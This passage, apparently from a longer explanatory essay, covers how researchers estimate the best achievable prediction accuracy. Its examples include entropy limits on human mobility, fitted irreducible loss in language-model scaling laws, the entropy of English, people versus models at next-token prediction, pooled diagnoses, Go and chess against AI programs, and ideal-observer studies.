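For a long sequence of events, such as the places a person visits, researchers often estimate a limit from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. A choice among 64 equally likely places has six bits, because six yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one.

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) used three months of phone records to study where people were from hour to hour. The records showed the nearest tower whenever somebody used their phone. For a typical user, about 70% of the hours had no record, so the researchers extrapolated to estimate what the entropy would be with complete data. They checked the extrapolation on 100 people with hourly records and dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps, leaving 45,000. The typical entropy was 0.8 bits, which is less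 uncertainty than in a choice between two equally likely places.

Fano's inequality, a theorem from the 1950s, converts entropy into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a predictor names the right place with probability Π. Somebody who wants to know the true place could first ask whether the prediction was right. The answer is worth at most H(Π) bits, where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). If the prediction was wrong, N − 1 places remain, and finding the right one takes at most log₂(N − 1) more bits. The entropy S therefore can't exceed the total:

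S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The highest Π that satisfies this is the limit. With 64 places and an accuracy of 93%, the right-hand side is 0.37 + 0.07 × 5.98, or about 0.8 bits. A higher accuracy would make the right-hand side smaller than the entropy, so nobody could predict this person's location more than about 93% of the time.

Song et al. found that the upper limit on the accuracy of location predictions was close to 93% for most users, including those who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres. Guessing each user's most common location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, so the best possible accuracy seemed to lie between 70% and 93%.

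Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Someone who is at home at 2 a.m. will almost certainly still be there at 3 a.m., and shorter intervals make the prediction even easier. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) estimated a limit of about 71% for predicting where people would go next, leaving out the time they stayed put.

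### Models that beat the entropy limit

In *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018) calculated limits by the same method for three other sets of location data. They then trained several models to predict the next place. The simplest used only the last two places, while recurrent neural networks can use information from much earlier in the sequence.

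| Data | Supposed limit | Model using the last two places | Best recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| Lake Geneva | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Beijing | 43% | 40% | 70% |

The networks exceeded all three limits by wide margins, and near Lake Geneva even the simple model exceeded the limit. These results undermine the method, though they don't refute the 93% figure, which came from different data and a different question.

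Fano's inequality is a theorem, so the error is probably in the entropy estimate. Researchers had calculated entropy with a technique from data compression, which measures how far one can read from each point in a sequence before meeting a pattern that hasn't occurred earlier. Longer repeats give a lower entropy estimate. But most of the patterns the technique finds are only one or two places long, and it misses connections between places that are far apart in the sequence. Kulkarni and colleagues found such connections in all three datasets. For example, a trip may depend on where the person was a week ago, with many varied stops in between. A method that misses this regularity treats the movements as more random than they are, so its entropy estimate is too high and the resulting limit on accuracy is too low. The published version, *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*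 (2019), calls the method "erroneous".

Fano's inequality can also be used in reverse, to find the highest entropy consistent with a given accuracy. With the 2,651 places in the Lyon data, a predictor can be right 76% of the time only if the entropy is at most 3.5 bits. The estimated entropy was 6.6 bits. So if the limit and the network's score refer to the same prediction task, the estimate was nearly twice the true value or more.

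Even with the correct entropy, the limit may be loose. It assumes the worst case, in which all places other than the predicted one are equally likely. It also depends on how many places count as possible, as *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) points out for systems that predict a customer's next choice. With 0.8 bits of entropy, the limit is 93% for 64 places but 86% for four. Including places where the person could never be makes the limit too high.

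*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) gives a simpler version of the inequality, in which the error is at least (S − 1) / log₂ N. This version gives almost the same limit as the full one for the Lyon data, but a negative limit for the phone users, which rules out no error rate. It can never give a limit above zero for a two-class task, because a yes-or-no question has at most one bit of entropy.

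### When to distrust an estimate

The methods fail in different directions, so it helps to know which assumption is most doubtful in a given case.

| Method | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Every item has a nearly identical neighbour, and the features keep all relevant information | The estimated Bayes error is usually too high |
| Soft labels used directly | There are many annotators, and their answers match the true probabilities | Too low with few annotators; too high if they miss information in the input |
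| Soft labels with isotonic calibration | The annotators' answers put the items in the right order | Too high if a better observer could separate items that the annotators confuse |
| Entropy and Fano's inequality | The entropy estimate captures every usable pattern, and the list of possible outcomes is right | The limit on accuracy is too low if it misses patterns, and too high if the list is too long |

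An estimate of the lowest possible error is clearly too high if a system makes fewer errors on enough new items with the same kind of answer key. The absence of such a system is weaker evidence for the estimate, because existing systems may miss the same patterns. Before 2018, researchers often checked the entropy limits against models that use only the last few steps, and these models tend to miss the same long-range patterns as the entropy estimate.

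Most of these faults make the ceiling seem lower than it is. Soft labels are especially risky for judging whether machines could outperform people, because they measure how uncertain the annotators are. If people overlook something in the input, their disagreement looks like irreducible error, and the ceiling appears to be near human level even if it isn't. A better test needs labels from someone who knows more than the people in the comparison, such as an annotator who has seen the full-size photograph.

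## Reading a limit off learning curves

Researchers can also estimate a limit from a machine's progress. They train it on more and more data, or build larger and larger versions of it, and calculate where the improvement would end. The usual formula is

loss = E + A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of training examples or the size of the model. Loss is a penalty for poor predictions, so lower is better. The term A × N^(−α), called a power law, shrinks towards zero as N grows, and a larger α makes it shrink faster. E stays the same however large N becomes, so researchers read it as the irreducible part of the loss.

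For systems that predict the next word, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the system gave the word that came next. Suppose a sentence is equally likely to continue with "tea" or "coffee". A system that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, and no system can do better, because 0.69 is the entropy of the choice, equal to one bit. A system that gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20, of which 0.51 is reducible.

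### Two limits for the same results

Suppose a company trains a system on five amounts of data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Two curves fit the results about equally well: 2.0 + 1.54 × N^(−0.2) and 1.0 + 2.52 × N^(−0.1), where N is the number of examples in thousands.

| Training examples | Measured loss | Curve with E = 2.0 | Curve with E = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.52 |
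| 3,000 | 3.25 | 3.24 | 3.26 |
| 10,000 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| 30,000 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| 100,000 | 2.60 | 2.61 | 2.59 |
| 1 million | – | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| 10 million | – | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| 100 million | – | 2.15 | 1.80 |

Both curves miss the measured losses by 0.01 on average. If repeated training runs differ by 2%, or about 0.05, these results can't show which curve is right. At 300,000 examples, the curves are still only 0.07 apart. At 1 million, ten times the largest amount measured, they are 0.12 apart, and a few more runs would probably show which one is right.

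Observing the limit itself takes far more data. A loss below 2.0 would directly rule out the higher limit, but even if E is 1.0, the company would need just over 10 million examples to get there. It would need about 10¹⁷ examples to bring the loss within 0.1 of its true limit.

### Published values of E

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) sketched a learning curve in three parts. With very little data, a system can only guess. As data is added, its error falls as a power law, then flattens at the irreducible error. They trained systems for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, but saw the final flattening only on toy problems. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended such curves to calculate how much data ambitious targets would require. Those targets came from experts and earlier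 estimates of irreducible error, so the limit was an input to the calculation.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues did obtain limits in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They trained models at OpenAI to predict pictures one colour value at a time. For pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, E was 3.12 when they fitted the curve to model size and 3.13 when they fitted it to computing power. For 32 by 32 pixels, the values were 2.20 and 2.21. The values for mathematical problems agreed less well, at 0.28 and 0.14, perhaps because of a setting used in training. For language they fitted a curve without E, because even the largest models of the time gave no meaningful estimate of its entropy.

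The best-known estimate for language came in 2022 from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models to find the best balance between model size and data, then used the results to build a model called Chinchilla. Their formula has one power law for model size and another for data. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) reports that they interpreted E as the entropy of natural text. They estimated E at 1.69 per token, where a token is a word or part of a word.

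In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its own fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 of the results and got 1.89 or 1.91, depending on whether the program compared logarithms of the losses or the losses themselves.

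| Fit to the Chinchilla results | E | Equally likely tokens with the same uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 5.4 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 6.2 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, logarithms | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, losses | 1.91 | 6.7 |

These differences are large compared with the improvement still available. A model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, has a loss 0.23 above the limit by the original formula and 0.16 above it by the 2024 formula. The change from 1.82 to 1.91 is also about three standard errors. The standard error covers chance variation in the results, but not the choice of which results to include or how to fit them.

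### How well the data determine E

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of language-model results, including Chinchilla's, and searched for the full range of curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best possible fit, so a better search would narrow it. But on synthetic data, even two fits within 1% of the best possible differed by a factor of 75.

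That invented example also shows that a fitted value of E can be misleading. The true curve is a power law that becomes less steep partway along, with no limit above zero. Mlodozeniec and Frei took ten points from it, added 2% noise and fitted the usual formula. At 300 times the largest computing power in the data, every fit within 1% of the best predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, while the true curve gives about 0.045. The predictions were too high because the bend in the curve looked like the approach to a limit.

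Fitting the curve without E does not solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that, for six language models of different sizes, leaving E out changed the estimate of α by nearly a factor of two and made the fit much worse. Some researchers treat E as an assumption. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) gives two kinds of model the same E because they predict the same data, and states that this is "not a claim that our observations at finite scale identify the asymptote".

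Training choices can also affect the fitted E. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small language models with many combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns. When they tried 4 combinations for each model size, they saw no power law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate curve. Small models are more sensitive to poor settings than large ones, so careless tuning raises the left end of the curve more than the right, which can change E.

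*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a fitted curve against larger runs left out of the fit. This is a good test of a forecast but a weak test of a limit. In the company's case, a run with three times as much data could agree with both curves. The Delphi project, whose results Mlodozeniec and Frei also used, set aside seven larger runs, the largest with about 300 times the computing power of the runs used for fitting. A test on runs that much larger can rule out many values of E, but curves that still predict nearly the same results at that scale will all pass it.

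### Flat curves caused by the method

A fitted E is a limit of the task only if a large enough model of that kind, with enough data, could learn the true probabilities exactly. Henighan and colleagues state this assumption. If it is false, the curve may flatten because the method has reached its own limit.

Hestness and colleagues saw this happen in speech recognition. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of training audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters kept improving well beyond that. Someone who had trained only the smallest model might have concluded that there was nothing more to learn from the recordings.

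Even a family of increasingly large models can give a misleading E. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes networks that compress the internal signals of a language model and then reconstruct them. A large enough network could reconstruct them perfectly, so the researchers expected E to be zero, but the formula fitted much worse without a positive E. They suspect that part of the signal is close to random noise, which such networks learn very slowly. On pure noise they measured an α of about 0.04, which means that making the network ten times larger removes only 9% of the remaining loss, a rate that is hard to distinguish from no progress over any practical range.

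Progress on one measure can also continue after another has levelled off. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their picture-predicting models to name the object in a photograph, larger models kept making fewer mistakes, even at sizes where the loss on predicting pictures had nearly reached its fitted limit. The last small reductions in loss may therefore reflect much of what a model needs to learn to recognise objects.

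### The entropy of English

People tried to measure the limit of next-word prediction long before modern language models. Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a game in which a player reads the beginning of a passage and guesses the next character, a letter or a space, until the guess is right. In one passage of 102 characters, the player guessed 79 characters on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only 8.

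Anyone who could guess in exactly the same way could reconstruct the passage from the numbers of guesses alone, so those numbers contain all the information in the text. Most of them are 1, so the passage contains little information, at most about 1.5 bits per character, compared with 4.76 bits if all 27 characters were equally likely. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, based on a larger experiment in which the player knew up to 100 preceding characters.

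Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019) that Shannon's wife was the only player. They repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions, and estimated 1.22 bits. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, for characters near the seventieth in a passage. They obtained 1.22 by fitting a curve and extending it to an unlimited amount of preceding text, so their estimate has the same weakness as a fitted E.

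Better guesses give a lower upper bound, whether a person or a machine makes them. *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* cites an upper bound of 1.75 bits from a simple model based on three-word sequences. According to Ren and colleagues, the best neural network had reached 1.08 bits by 2019, which is below their own estimate from human guesses, though on different text. They prefer human guesses because the machine figures reflect the quality of the model as well as the complexity of the language, but estimates from human guesses also depend on the skill of the people guessing.

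The limit also depends on how much of the text the predictor can see. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four language models and found that predictions of web text kept improving as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Predictions of poetry did seem to level off, at a higher entropy. English therefore has no single entropy for all kinds of text and all lengths of context.

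The values of E fitted to the Chinchilla results are 2.4 to 2.7 bits per token. Tokens in Scheibner and colleagues' data average four to five characters, so these values are roughly equivalent to 0.5 to 0.7 bits per character. That is near the bottom of Shannon's range and about half the estimate from the online game. The texts differ, and one of them includes punctuation and capital letters, but a gap this large suggests that human players were well short of the best possible predictions.

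### People and models at next-word prediction

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models directly. Sixty people read random pieces of web text one token at a time and guessed each next token before seeing it. They were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses, while OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, was more accurate than any of the participants. Practice made little difference. Seven people who did the task for roughly five hours each scored between 26% and 32%.

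The game put people at some disadvantage, because they don't naturally think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. In a second game, people judged which of two tokens was more likely to be the real one and how confident they were, and they again did worse than small models. This result is less certain, because some players found the scoring confusing, and people are poor at stating precise probabilities.

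*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better than people because they store more general knowledge. That matters when judging whether they understand language better, but it doesn't change where the ceiling is. If knowing a rare surname helps predict the next token, a person who doesn't know it is making a reducible error.

People lost to the models at predicting text, even though the models wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue a sentence, whereas a predictor has to judge how likely every possible continuation is. Ordinary conversation gives people little practice at that.

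Most of the loss in this task is probably unavoidable, but human performance is still far from the ceiling. According to fits to the Chinchilla results, about 90% of the loss of a model that size is irreducible, since many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. People guessed wrong 71% of the time and GPT-3 44% of the time, so even if all of GPT-3's errors were unavoidable, people could still lower their error rate by 27 percentage points.

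## Comparing people with one another and with perfect performance

People are much worse at next-word prediction than it is possible to be, but the size of the gap became clear only when language models beat them. Researchers can find such gaps before a machine outperforms people by pooling several people's answers or checking whether experts still improve when they get better tools. In the few tasks where a computer can work out the perfect answer, they can also count people's mistakes exactly.

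### Pooling judgments

Suppose three inspectors judge each factory part from the same photograph. Each is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right (51.2% of parts) or exactly two are (38.4%), for a total of 89.6%. With five inspectors, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. The vote uses only the photograph, so the ceiling must be at least 94.2%, which is at least 14 points above a single inspector's accuracy.

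Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose instead that every inspector misjudges the same 15% of the parts, while their mistakes on the other parts are independent. Each inspector still judges 80% of all parts correctly, but voting improves accuracy much less.

| Inspectors voting | Right if all mistakes are independent | Right if 15% of parts mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
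| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 85.0% |

If pooling hardly helps, people must share most of their errors. The photographs may be ambiguous, in which case the inspectors are close to the ceiling. Or the inspectors may all have learned from the same manual, which omits a type of crack that someone else could see. Close agreement, as between the careful transcribers of telephone calls, has the same two possible explanations. A large gain from pooling is easier to interpret because it shows that individuals were missing something in the input.

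Doctors gain a great deal from combining their diagnoses. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students read about a patient and list possible diagnoses. An answer counted as right if the intended diagnosis was among the first three listed. Individuals were right in 62.5% of cases.

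To pool the answers, the researchers gave each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then added up the weights for each diagnosis and kept the three with the highest totals. Accuracy rose to about 75% for pairs, 80% for groups of five and 85.6% for groups of nine. This method favours groups a little, because a doctor who lists a single diagnosis has one chance to be right and a group usually has three. But when the researchers counted only one diagnosis per person and one per group, groups of nine were still 19.7 percentage points more accurate than individuals. Pooling also helped more than specialist knowledge. Specialists were right in 66.3% of cases from their own field, while pairs of people from other fields were right in 77.7%.

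Even the groups were below the ceiling. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,133 cases from the same platform with a different scoring method. Individual doctors left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and groups of five did so in 22%. The researchers also tested five language models, all now obsolete, and the most successful found the right diagnosis in 32% of the cases that the groups had missed. So at least 7 of the groups' 22 percentage points of error were reducible. The true figure is probably much higher, because the platform's editors check that each description contains enough information to support the right diagnosis.

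The language models agreed with one another more than with the doctors, especially when the models were wrong, so a vote among them could not remove their shared mistakes. Adding a single doctor's answers improved every model's accuracy, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor.

### Models that outperform their labellers

Voting also explains how a model can learn from imperfect people and end up better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to continue written records of chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Ratings summarise a player's results, and someone rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91% of the points, with a draw counting as half a point.

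The first two models reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500. A player with that rating should score more than 90% of the points against anyone in the first model's training data.

Suppose 40% of the players find the best move in some position, and 10% choose each of six bad moves. A model that imitates the players exactly finds the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't outperform the best of its teachers if all of them contribute equally to every position. But users can lower a model's temperature, a setting that makes it pick its likelier choices more often. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results, so the best move's share rises to 73%. Near zero, the model plays the best move every time, as if the players had voted.

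In the experiment, the models surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's agreement with Stockfish, a leading chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6% of moves. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake. Different players make it at different moments, so a vote among them removes many of these mistakes.

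The third model did no better than the best players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does. Stronger players' choices also varied less in the positions that came up often enough to measure. If stronger players share a misunderstanding, a vote among them won't correct it.

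Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with invented facts and simulated experts. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts and their mistakes were random, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. They also describe two other ways a model can surpass its sources, neither of which requires people's errors to be independent. Experts may write mostly about what they know, so more of the model's training text about law comes from lawyers than from cryptographers. A model may also combine facts when no single expert knew them all, such as a person's country of birth from one expert and that country's capital from another.

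The accuracy of the labels is therefore a poor guide to how good the trained model can become. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of models that this depends on the part of the labellers' errors that the model learns. Random mistakes tend to cancel out with enough data, but a model can learn consistent ones, such as the factory annotators' habit of missing short cracks.

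### Go players after AlphaGo

Experts who have stopped improving have not necessarily reached a limit, as professional Go shows. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and players soon gained access to similar programs for training.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, assessed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, considering only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they used the Go program KataGo to generate its own choice and estimate how much the human choice reduced the chance of winning. The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

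Moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average, and novel moves by 1.1 points. A novel move is the first in each game to produce a sequence nobody had recorded before. Novel moves had previously been about 0.6 points worse than others, but after 2016 they were only 0.1 points worse. These small gains add up over the many moves in a game. On a similar measure, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that winners' moves fell short of a program's choices by 3.43 on average and losers' moves by 3.88, a difference of only 0.45.

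The improvement could have come from memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 did too, and by that point almost every game has reached a position that no earlier game contained. Players also improved at responding to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. KataGo's ratings may still somewhat favour players who train with such programs, because those players may pick up the programs' preferences as well as their skill.

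*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises two other studies that suggest the programs helped players improve. In one, the quality of play began to rise after a free program came out in early 2017 and levelled off two points higher within two years. In the other, Korean players in the army without access to such programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

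The new plateau is also below the ceiling. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had a rating above 3,900, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, AlphaGo Zero also won by 89 games to 11 against the version that had defeated Ke Jie, the world's top player. After losing, Ke Jie said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go".

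Chess players improved more gradually. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves from the games of leading players between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish's choices. The top 20 players' decisions improved from the late 1990s, when strong programs became available on home computers, and levelled off in the early 2010s. The arrival of programs based on neural networks made no clear difference to their play. The version of Stockfish in the study has a rating of over 3,550, about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. Carlsen could expect to score less than 2% against it by the standard formula, though the exact figure is uncertain because such programs are rated mostly on games against one another.

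Continued improvement proves that experts were below the ceiling, but a plateau is only weak evidence that they have reached it. Professional Go players had strong incentives to improve and decades of shared knowledge, yet their play still got better once they could learn from stronger AI programs.

### Chess endgames with known answers

A program that beats every human may still make mistakes, so comparing people with it gives only a lower bound on how far they fall short of perfect performance. For some chess positions, people can be compared with perfect play itself. Computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces by starting from finished games and working backwards. The resulting tables show whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly.

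Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these tables to check moves from real games. They defined a blunder as a move that worsens the outcome under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. They excluded positions that were already lost, since no move can make those worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by online players, mostly amateurs in very fast games, and 880,000 by strong tournament players. The ceiling is zero blunders, because every position has at least one move that preserves the outcome.

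The researchers call the share of legal moves that are blunders a position's blunder potential, β. A player who moves at random blunders with probability β. Real players behave roughly as if each sound move were c times as likely as each blunder, which gives

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the online players and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. The formula then implies these approximate rates:

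| Legal moves that are blunders | Random player | Online players | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8% |

Strong players are therefore close to perfect in easy endgames and clearly below the ceiling in difficult ones. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. An average over all positions would hide this difference and would change with the mix of positions.

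People also tend to go wrong in the same positions. In a set of decisions of which half were blunders, predictions of whether the player had blundered were right 75% of the time when based on features of the position and 55% of the time when based on the two players' ratings. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The stronger players seem to have learned from experience a rule that fails in those positions, so a vote among them might not correct the mistake.

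People do better with more time. In a longer 2017 version of the study, online players with ten seconds left for the rest of the game blundered in about 5 to 7.5% of positions, depending on their skill. With almost no time left, players at every level blundered in about 11%. But players blundered on only 4% of the moves they made almost instantly, compared with over 8% of those that took more than three seconds. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* also finds that longer thought is associated with a lower chance of choosing the best move. This is probably because players think longer about harder positions. To measure how much extra time helps, researchers would have to give people different amounts of time on the same problems.

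### Material handicaps

Solved endgames cover only a small part of chess. For whole games, a handicap gives a rough measure of how far people are from perfect play. The stronger side starts without one or more pieces, and players measure the handicap in pawns, with a knight worth about three.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that top chess players could still beat the first programs to overtake them if given a one-pawn handicap. Programs can now give a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. The essay estimates that a three-pawn handicap is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Programs are gaining the third pawn somewhat more slowly than they gained the first two, but it is too early to say that progress has stopped.

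A side that starts two pawns down would normally lose to perfect play. If a program wins from there, the champion must have made mistakes, so the win is direct evidence that people have room to improve. It is weaker evidence of how close programs are to perfection, because winning from a lost position depends on setting problems that people find hard, and a program could get better at this without making fewer mistakes of its own. Tables of solved endgames rate two losing moves the same, even if one would fool most opponents and the other would fool nobody. Getting the best possible score against people may therefore require a different style of play from the one that is best against a perfect opponent.

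### Ideal observers

In perception research, the experimenter creates the pictures or sounds and therefore knows the probabilities that the best possible predictor needs. Researchers call that predictor the ideal observer. They compare its sensitivity with a person's, where sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signals for two classes, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Efficiency is the squared ratio:

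efficiency = (d′ of the person / d′ of the ideal observer)²

In the factory's tapping test, where the lowest possible error was 16%, the average pitches are 10 Hz apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 Hz. The ideal observer therefore has a d′ of 10/5 = 2. An inspector who misjudges 31% of the same readings has a d′ of 1, and an efficiency of (1/2)² = 25%. The ratio is squared because averaging four independent readings only doubles d′. An efficiency of 25% means that the inspector does as well as an ideal observer with a quarter of the data.

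People can be quite efficient in simple tasks. In 1978 the physiologist Horace Barlow measured how well people detect that one random pattern has more dots than another, and found efficiencies of up to about 50%. A year later, Barlow and Barney Reeves reported about 25% for detecting mirror symmetry in such patterns.

Efficiency is much lower for more complex shapes. In 1995, Bosco Tjan and colleagues showed people pictures of a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid in visual noise, and found that they named the objects with efficiencies of 3 to 8%. Denis Pelli and colleagues studied reading in the same way, and reported in 2003 that efficiency for words falls in inverse proportion to the number of letters, even when the reader knows that the word is one of only five very common ones. An ideal observer would compare the whole picture with each of the five words. People apparently need to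 identify the letters separately, even after a lifetime of reading.

Even when people have low efficiency, a machine may have little room to be more accurate. If the factory's meter were four times as precise, the ideal observer would have a d′ of 8 and make almost no mistakes. An inspector with the same 25% efficiency would have a d′ of 4 and misjudge 2.3% of the parts, so no machine could improve on the inspector by more than 2.3 percentage points. With the original meter, the same efficiency leaves room for an improvement of 15 points. A machine's advantage over people should therefore be small when the signal is very clear, as with clean speech, and larger when the signal is noisy but still informative. The advantage shrinks again when noise destroys so much information that even the ideal observer has to guess.

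Researchers can calculate an ideal observer's performance only when they know how the input was generated. Nobody has a formula for the probability of every possible recording of a conversation, or of every possible x-ray of a patient with a given disease. Results from artificial tasks can suggest how well people use noisy information in general, but they can't establish the ceiling for tasks such as transcribing conversations or reading x-rays.

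### The argument from evolution

People seem closer to the ceiling at noticing dots than at playing Go, possibly because of evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that seeing and moving feel easy because evolution had improved them over a very long time, while abstract reasoning is a recent ability that people find hard. If so, human perception might be near the ceiling, and machines should surpass people mainly in calculation and other tasks that our ancestors never faced.

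The best evidence for this comes from the senses. In 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people in the dark could see a flash when the light-sensitive cells in their eyes absorbed only about 5 to 14 photons, the smallest units of light. Later experiments showed that one such cell can respond to a single photon, the least light any cell could detect.

People can, however, fall well short of perfect performance when interpreting what their senses detect. Recognising solid objects is an ancient skill, yet people used less than a tenth of the available information in the experiment with wedges and cones. Understanding speech in noise must also have long been useful, but ordinary listeners made nearly three times as many errors as a machine on noisy English sentences. Natural selection favours improving an ability only while the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, such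 as the large amount of energy that brain tissue uses. An animal that already recognises predators in time gains little from being able to recognise them in worse light than it ever encounters.

There are counterexamples in calculation too. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. In draughts, a far harder game, Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in over forty years of play. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a player who almost never loses must be fairly close to the ceiling, unless his opponents often fail to exploit his mistakes. Humans did not evolve to play draughts, but the game is small enough for an exceptional player to master.

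Moravec's argument was mainly about why perception is hard to program. It helps explain why computers could do arithmetic decades before they could transcribe a telephone call. But how long machines take to match people depends on how hard human abilities are to reproduce, and an ability can be very hard to reproduce even if it is far from the best possible.

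## Limits set by chance: weather and life outcomes

Nobody can predict the weather or the course of a child's life perfectly, because both depend partly on things that nobody can measure in time. Better methods have improved weather forecasts far more than predictions of life outcomes. AI models can now forecast hurricanes three days ahead as accurately as earlier models could two days ahead, but 160 research teams with thousands of facts about each family could barely predict which teenagers would do well at school.

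### How small errors grow

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The estimate is always slightly wrong, because instruments are imperfect and there are gaps between them, and the error grows as the forecast runs forward. If the error doubles every five days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches eight times its initial size, the forecast is useful for 15 days. Halving the initial error would extend this to 20 days, and each further halving would add another five days, with no fixed limit.

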